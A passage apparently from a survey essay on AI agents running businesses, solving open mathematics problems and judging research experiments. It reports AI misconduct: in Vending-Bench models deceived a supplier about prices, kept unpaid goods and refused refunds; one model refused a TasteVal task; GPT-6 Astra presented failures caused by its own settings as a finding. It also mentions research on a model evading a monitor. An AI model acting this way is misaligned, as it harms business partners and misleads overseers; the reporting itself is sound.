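Some of the profits also came from dishonesty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. The score counts only the final bank balance, so a model gains from behaviour that could make a real company lose its suppliers or end up in court. Dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score, though, since Andon Labs never caught GPT-6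 Astra lying.

Other researchers have criticised the method. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that language models play the suppliers, so the same strategy can meet a generous supplier in one run and a stubborn one in the next. *AutoVend* (2026) adds that a final balance gives little indication of why a model succeeded or failed.

Real customers have been harder to handle than simulated ones. When Andon Labs and Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine in Anthropic's office, employees talked it into steep discounts and it lost money at first, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Another Claude model, running a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

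The newest models have since tried to start companies. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each founded five online businesses with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours, which is hardly long enough to judge a new company, all 15 had lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude Fable 5.2's businesses had made 11 sales, Gemini 4 Neon's one and GPT-6.2 Astra's none. Astra still came first because it had lost the least, an average of $89 per business, though a model that spent nothing would have ranked higher.

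## Solving open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI models solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They couldn't have copied the answers from experts, because no expert had them. This suggests that learning from people doesn't set a firm limit on a model's judgement. Solutions to these problems are also easier to check than business advice or a diagnosis, because a valid proof settles the question whatever mathematicians had believed.

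### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules of logic. AI companies mostly use one called Lean. To show in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician defines "even" as twice some whole number, calls the two numbers $2k$ and $2m$, and gives $k+m$ as the whole number whose double is their sum. Lean then confirms that $2k+2m=2(k+m)$ and accepts the proof.

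Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intend it to mean, a limit that NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* also explains. If a file defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a proof that there are infinitely many primes, even though it would show nothing about primes. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, but can skip the steps in between. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, takes up about 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*.

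A checker's verdicts can also serve as rewards in outcome training. A model writes many attempted proofs, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the steps of the accepted proofs. AlphaProof learned this way, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from games it had won and lost. But the model can't tell from rejections alone which failed attempt had the best idea, so on a hard problem it still needs some sense of what is worth pursuing.

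### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample using the company's Claude Fable 5 model, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. The conjecture first appeared in 1884, according to *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (2026), and the mathematician Stephen Smale later listed it among the main problems for the 21st century.

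The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move each point in space to another point by polynomial formulas, which use only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, neighbouring points go to different places, so the map is reversible locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map. This is easy to prove in one dimension, where the determinant is the slope. A polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a straight line such as $3x+2$, which never takes the same value twice.

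A counterexample therefore needs polynomial formulas, a constant non-zero determinant, and two different points that land in the same place. Alpöge's map sends $(x,y,z)$ to

$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ f_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ f_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

Start with the point $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$. Every term vanishes except the $z$ in the first formula, so the point goes to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Now take $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. Here $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and the formulas give

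$$f_1 = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14 \qquad f_2 = -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8} = 0 \qquad f_3 = 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2} = 0$$

The two points land in the same place, and so does a third, $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. No map can reverse that.

To find the determinant, differentiate each formula with respect to $x$, $y$ and $z$ and arrange the nine results in a grid. Wherever $x=0$, this gives

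$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 3yz+7y^3 & 8y & 1\\ 3z+12y^2 & 1 & 0\\ 2 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = -2$$

whatever $y$ and $z$ are. The general calculation is longer, but everything containing a variable cancels and the answer is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with Isabelle, another proof checker. The example also works in every higher dimension if the extra coordinates stay unchanged. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

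Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that the determinant of a map of this degree could have well over a thousand coefficients, and all but the constant had to be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

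A geometric explanation of the counterexample appeared within days. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, which normally has three roots. Any of these could be the linear factor's root, so three different pairs of factors produce the same cubic. But as long as the linear factor's root is different from the quadratic's roots, a small change can't swap them, and the cubic still determines the factors locally. The counterexample is this multiplication, restricted to a three-dimensional set of pairs. It is still surprising that polynomial formulas can relabel one such set as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao checked this by calculation but had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

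Arno van den Essen had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985. In September, his paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) showed how someone could have reached a counterexample with very elementary mathematics. This suggests that a lack of theory hadn't held people back. However, he already knew that a counterexample existed, which makes looking for one much more attractive.

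### The unit distance problem

Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, most points have four nearest neighbours, which makes about $2n$ pairs. Erdős found more pairs by using a distance that occurs in more directions. Since 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives about $8n$ pairs.

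If the distance is chosen better and better as $n$ grows, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could reach $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. The model proved that some arrangements do. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, checks and simplifies the proof. Its explicit version has an $\varepsilon$ of about $6\times10^{-38}$, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture, since any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero would do so.

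Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. The model used larger number systems of the same general kind. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this looked hopeless because in any one such system the method gives exactly Erdős's rate of growth, so nothing suggests that a different system would help. The gain appears only in a sequence of systems with more and more dimensions, while the primes used to build the points stay fixed. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the dimensions grow, but he found the idea daunting because such constructions take a long time to work through and often fail.

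Most people had been trying to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about it a little, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. A model that simply adopted the experts' majority view would have shared their error. Instead, a large majority of the actual model's written reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. Arul Shankar takes this as a sign of some mixture of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a habit of attempting constructions.

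In October, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. Researchers had relied on it for about 25 years, Port notes in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*.

### Were the ideas new?

Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients of the unit distance proof to earlier work in number theory. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Shankar, however, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".

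Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by something like $2^k+t$, where $k$ is the number of bits needed to write down the hints an expert is given and $t$ is the time she then takes to reconstruct the proof. The $2^k$ term is there because, without the hints, she could in principle try every possibility. For the unit distance proof, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to let the number systems grow while the primes stay small. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for the best human work on a closely related problem, which used several surprising ideas.

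Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right experts, given about as much time as they spent studying the AI's proof, would have found a counterexample themselves. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. The proof therefore looks like the clear example of interpolation that Cunningham lacked in 2023, though outcome training may have helped produce it.

Gowers had at first misunderstood the news and spent an evening believing the model had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by luck. He also expected progress to continue, and by November models were proving results of the kind that had worried him.

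On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. For a grid of four numbers $a,b,c,d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For a 13-by-13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion products. There are shortcuts for computing the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. A proof has to rule out every such shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of.

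Computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. For an $n$-by-$n$ grid, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps grows at least as fast as

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive $c$, and OpenAI's has $5/4$ in place of $4/3$. A polynomial $n^k$ equals $e^{k\log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $\log n$ multiplied by any fixed $k$, so no polynomial is enough. The best known method takes about $2^n$ steps, which is far more than either bound, so the true difficulty is still unknown.

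Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. OpenAI published nine more papers the next day, including one that gives the exact rate at which the work of multiplying two grids of numbers must grow with their size. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with more than two dimensions. A method that solves several old problems is better evidence of new ideas than a single clever combination. Bubeck's modest description of the unit distance proof may therefore not fit the work published six months later.

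### Who chose the problem, and who solved it

Solving an open problem involves choosing the problem and an approach, recognising a promising step and judging whether the result matters. People and models have divided these judgements differently from case to case.

Science News reports in *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* that OpenAI's researchers gave their model the unit distance conjecture and left it to work on its own. The model tried ideas from many parts of mathematics, moving quickly from one to the next. When it reached the crucial one, Shankar writes, it developed that idea methodically. The model therefore both found the crucial idea and recognised its importance. Mathematicians later produced a simpler version, but the original proof was already valid.

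The record for the Jacobian counterexample is less detailed. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. That doesn't establish who decided to look for a counterexample or who noticed that a particular construction was promising. Humans and AI also both contributed to the follow-up work. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits an AI-assisted comment by Andy Jiang with a geometric explanation one day later. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) supplied the main idea for a wider family of examples and had Claude help with the proofs.

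In another case, described in *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), someone told ChatGPT that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related claim, the Gaussian Moments Conjecture, might also have a small counterexample. ChatGPT built a counterexample in four variables without further help, and Claude then found one in three variables.

A paper of 23 November by the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gives a linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which connects every point in a network using the smallest total length of links, such as cables between towns. Linear time means that twice as many possible links take about twice as much work. Aaronson reports the three researchers' statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with almost no human intellectual help, and that their own part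 was to verify, simplify and clarify.

The 2008 Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about how much structure a problem needs before a quantum computer can solve it exponentially faster than an ordinary one. David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence built a system around an unreleased Anthropic model, gave it the conjecture and checked the results. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the system found a proof on the third day. The proof built on earlier human work, but its key step was a new inequality.

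| Result | Chose the problem | Chose the approach | Recognised the key step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | OpenAI's researchers | Model | Model |
| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew prompted the question | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gaussian Moments Conjecture | Person, who suggested a small counterexample | Models, within that suggestion | Models |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic's proof) | Unclear, but Valiant posed it | Model, which Anthropic credits with the discovery | Model |
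| Minimum spanning tree | Probably the three computer scientists | Mostly the model | Mostly the model |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Turturean | Probably the system | Probably the system |

In every row, people had already stated the problem or one closely related to it, and had usually spent decades establishing that it mattered. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. The models' approach requires much less judgement about what to attempt, because failed attempts do little harm and a checker can discard them.

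Wood points out that a published proof doesn't show how often AI has produced supposed proofs that were wrong. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a sceptical essay on the unit distance result, argues that OpenAI probably tried many Erdős problems before solving one, and notes that a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. These are good reasons not to infer a model's success rate from its most famous proof. But the proof is no less of an achievement, and luck on one list of problems is a poor explanation for the run of results that followed.

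Importance is harder to score, because no checker can measure it. The minimum spanning tree algorithm settles an old theoretical question, but earlier methods were already so close to linear time that engineers may never notice the difference. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asks whether a proof has taught us something about its subject. His answer for the unit distance proof is a qualified yes. The proof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people suspected, but it didn't supply the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

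Peter Woit, in *End of Civilization News*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked on Erdős's problems partly for publicity before selling shares to the public. He also quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze as saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. By that standard, a correct proof that nobody yet understands is unfinished, though it still answers the question. Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories and asking interesting questions soon.

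## Choosing experiments and predicting their results

Each scientific experiment uses up time, money or materials, whereas a model working on mathematics can try many hopeless ideas with few resources. The baker whose loaves keep collapsing can test one change a day. If the yeast is to blame, she finds out in one day if she tests it first, but in three if she tests the flour and the oven before it. We can therefore score her choice of experiments by how soon she finds the fault, without asking other bakers whether her choices looked sensible.

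Most experiments in AI research involve training a model and measuring how good it is, so computing time is the main resource they use. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this to measure part of research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, methods and experiments are worth pursuing. By its definition, someone who matches an expert's result with half the computing time has twice the expert's taste in experiments. Other tests, such as Anthropic's TASTE, score models on how often they agree with researchers' preferences.

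### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight open-ended problems in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers, but they published a similar problem that they didn't use. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts unseen text, and every language counts equally. The raw text is full of spam and cookie notices, and it contains over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu. In a sample exchange, the researcher starts by giving each language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. A later experiment might test whether so much repetition does harm.

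The researcher, who may be a person or a model, only describes experiments in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs, runs them and reports the results, so the researcher's programming skill doesn't affect the score. Nobody tells the agent which kind of researcher it is working for. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. The researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from a hidden set.

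Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt on each task became the standard, and a model's compute multiplier is

$$\frac{\text{computing hours the best expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{computing hours the model needed to reach score } s}$$

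Here $s$ is the lower of the two final scores, and the side that got it is counted as taking the full 40 hours. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over six runs per task and then over tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another cancel out.

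| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

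Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, but its final results were only 14% better, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. The two figures are compatible because each further improvement takes more computing. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time her computing time doubles and reaches 1 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead of her reaches 1 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient, but its score after 40 hours is only 1.1.

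The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers vary enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks, though its multiplier on the other seven was almost the same (2.25). Its figure is also indirect. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, comparing the two shows only how soon it did so. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0, then converted the result into human units using other models that they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the expert.

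In other ways the test disadvantaged the models. It compared each model's average score across all its runs with the best score among about three people on each task, a standard that resembles Cunningham's toughest but with a very small panel. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123. Jaffe and Sherburn note that models might do much better with an equal budget.

The best models are also improving quickly. Their multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, although their final scores show no such acceleration.

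### What TasteVal leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so TasteVal can't measure whether a model would have picked a problem worth solving. They also supplied a quick, reliable score, whereas researchers often have to work out what counts as progress. To see how much the score helps, they hid it on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four tasks, drops of this size could be due to chance. The experts had been able to see their scores and might also have done worse without them, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with experts who couldn't see theirs.

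When the score was hidden, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and those results often predicted the real score poorly.

Inventiveness played little part in the results. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final solutions by novelty. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. By the same classification, 20% of the experts' solutions followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of the parts. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new method and get it to beat a well-tuned old one, so these results may not show whether experts can invent new methods.

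The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This did little harm because Jaffe and Sherburn had picked tasks with low noise, but in a field such as medicine or psychology the same habit would produce many false discoveries.

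### Predicting a result before anyone has it

Someone who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it, and can spend the computing on something less certain.

The best-known test of this skill is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Participants see two versions of the abstract of a recent neuroscience paper, one real and one with the findings changed, and pick the real one. The language models averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists. The neuroscientists who rated their own expertise highest were right 66% of the time.

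Luo and colleagues checked which version of each abstract the models assigned a higher probability as text. Because the models did no reasoning about the abstracts, this test comes about as close as any modern one to judging imitation training alone. A changed finding could leave traces in the wording that make the task easier, but the models did much worse when they were given only the altered passages, so they were also using the background and methods. A network trained on thousands of noisy studies may have averaged them into a better estimate of what usually happens than a specialist can form from the few hundred she remembers.

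Results in machine learning were harder to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked human experts and language models which idea had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 pairs with known results, and given a tool for searching papers, was right 64.4% of the time. It reached 77% on a larger set covering more subjects. OpenAI's o3, without that training, did no better than chance even with the same search tool. Imitation and general training were not enough here, but training on a few thousand known results made a model more accurate than the experts, although they had set a very low standard.

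Jaffe and Sherburn tested newer models on 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. Each model read the description of an experiment and the earlier results from the same attempt, then predicted the next score. Its error was

$$\frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between earlier scores}}$$

If earlier experiments scored 3.0, 2.8 and 2.7, the average change is 0.15, so a prediction that is off by 0.06 has an error of 0.06/0.15, or 0.4. Always predicting that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would average at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask the experts to make these predictions, so we don't know how accurate people would be.

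Predicting results may also help with choosing experiments. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it often wrote down a predicted score and the conditions for stopping an experiment early. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, although the margin of error includes no gain.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a more general test, in which a model has to pick the better of two ways forward in a long research or engineering task. An answer counts only if the model picks the correct option in both orders of presentation. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Guessing separately for each order would score 25%, and guessing once and keeping the same option for both orders would score 50%, so even the best model did only modestly better than consistent guessing.

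### When a researcher has taken a wrong turn

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares models with the company's own researchers at choosing the next step in an investigation. In sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, a later model, 64% of the time.

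These figures favour the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the person was known to have gone wrong. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If we look only at the researcher's mistakes, the model will have the better idea about 80% of the time, even though it is no better overall. Real mistakes are related, since people tend to go wrong at hard moments, when a model is likely to go wrong too. So 64% doesn't establish that Mythos Preview is better or worse than the researchers.

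Anthropic acknowledges that this "isn't a like-for-like comparison", and reports in a footnote that on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every choice were either strong or a wrong turn, a model with win rates of 20% and 64% respectively would win half of all comparisons only if about two thirds of the researchers' choices were wrong turns. That would be a very poor record for professional researchers, so at the time they were probably still choosing better than the models overall.

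The footnote also suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring its own kind. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict what would have happened if they had. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another, because they were all tested on the same 129 moments. By that measure, they improved a good deal in five months.

### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

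Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on ones that needed judgement.

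In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though its own token limit had caused them.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two newer ones, met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault is especially damaging because a researcher who can't tell that someone else's draft is better will also struggle to see what is wrong with her own.

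Epoch's scale stops at the level of an acceptable employee, so it can show where a model falls short of that level but not where it might surpass people. Employees may also sometimes miss a requirement, but mistaking a faulty set-up for a discovery is a serious error for anyone, and the model made it in the kind of work TasteVal is meant to measure.

### Agents that test many ideas

In August 2026 AI agents did better than people at a different research job. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude agents to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on public benchmarks and tried again. They reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Anthropic reports that,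 for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The human figure comes from ideas by 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best ideas with the average human idea, which favours the agents. If both sides' ideas were equally good on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten would beat the average by about 31 points through selection alone. Selection therefore probably accounts for some of the 65-point gap. The agents found their good ideas by testing, which is real research, but the result is better evidence for their whole process than for their taste.

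An earlier project had a similar imbalance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The measure of success was

$$\frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's score if trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

Two human researchers reached 0.23 in about a week. Anthropic reports that nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two people worked ordinary weeks, the agents spent about ten times as long on the problem. The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

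Testing more ideas can make up for having weaker ones. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five, and who has time to test five, has a 67% chance of at least one success. An agent whose ideas work one time in ten, but which can test fifty, has a chance of over 99%. This can't explain the TasteVal result, because Opus 5.5 had the same computing budget as the people and proposed about half as many experiments.

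### Why the results differ

The models did best where they could see a trustworthy score while they worked. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. The model can correct itself after each result in such a task, so it doesn't need a good first guess or much insight into its own work. Epoch's tasks supplied no score, so the models had to judge whether a finding was real and whether a draft was good enough, and they did this badly. Performance on TasteVal also fell when the score was hidden, though the drop is statistically uncertain.

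This also limits what we can learn from TasteVal about a human ceiling. Opus 5.5 learned from the outcome of every experiment it ran, so it could correct misjudgements picked up from people. BrainBench is better evidence that a model can out-judge the experts through imitation alone, but it covers only predicting results, not deciding what to study.

The other difference is how new the answer has to be. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. But this comparison favours humans, because a published technique is one that worked, whereas Anthropic's use of wrong turns favoured the AI. Most human teams given the same question would probably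 fail to match the technique too.

A larger study found the same weakness. Over 12 weeks, 936 AI agents each led their own study within broad themes set by people. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. The agents tended to produce small variations on existing benchmarks.

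People who work with the strongest agents describe a similar division of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. The success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists say the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Those who work on the first stage of training had developed some ideas jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

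## Judging research proposals and papers

Somebody has to decide whether a research project is worth doing before any experiments are run, and it may take ten years to find out whether they were right. If a committee rejects a proposal, nobody learns what the researchers would have found. TasteVal avoided this problem because every task had a score that the researcher could improve within hours. Most tests of scientific judgement have no such score, so their designers mark models against researchers' preferences, journals' acceptance decisions or citation counts. EuroExec's checklists had the same weakness.

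Opinions can still reveal a better judge if the experts' mistakes are mostly noise. Suppose an expert picks the better of two proposals with probability $p$, a model does so with probability $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Two experts who are each right 87% of the time agree on 77% of pairs. A model that is always right agrees with either expert on 87% of pairs, so agreement above 77% would be a sign that a model judges better than they do.

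Now suppose that in 30% of the pairs the worse proposal is the more fashionable one, and that each expert picks the better one only 13% of the time in those pairs. Two experts still agree on 77% of all pairs. But the perfect model agrees with an expert on only 65% (0.7 × 87% + 0.3 × 13%), so it appears to be a worse judge than the experts. Because the experts agree with one another equally often in both cases, we can't use their agreement to tell whether a low score means bad judgement or unusually good judgement.

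### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

The 77% is a real test result from *TASTE*, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026. In the test, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. This research tries to understand and reduce the risks from AI systems. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so there are few outcomes to check it against.

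Baig and colleagues gave 93 proposals by human researchers to Claude Opus 4.6 and had it infer questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own, kept 45, and had the model write 135 new proposals in response to them. One was to test whether a model running inside a monitoring program can pick up clues, such as delays, that help it get past the monitor.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first working alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair.

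| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

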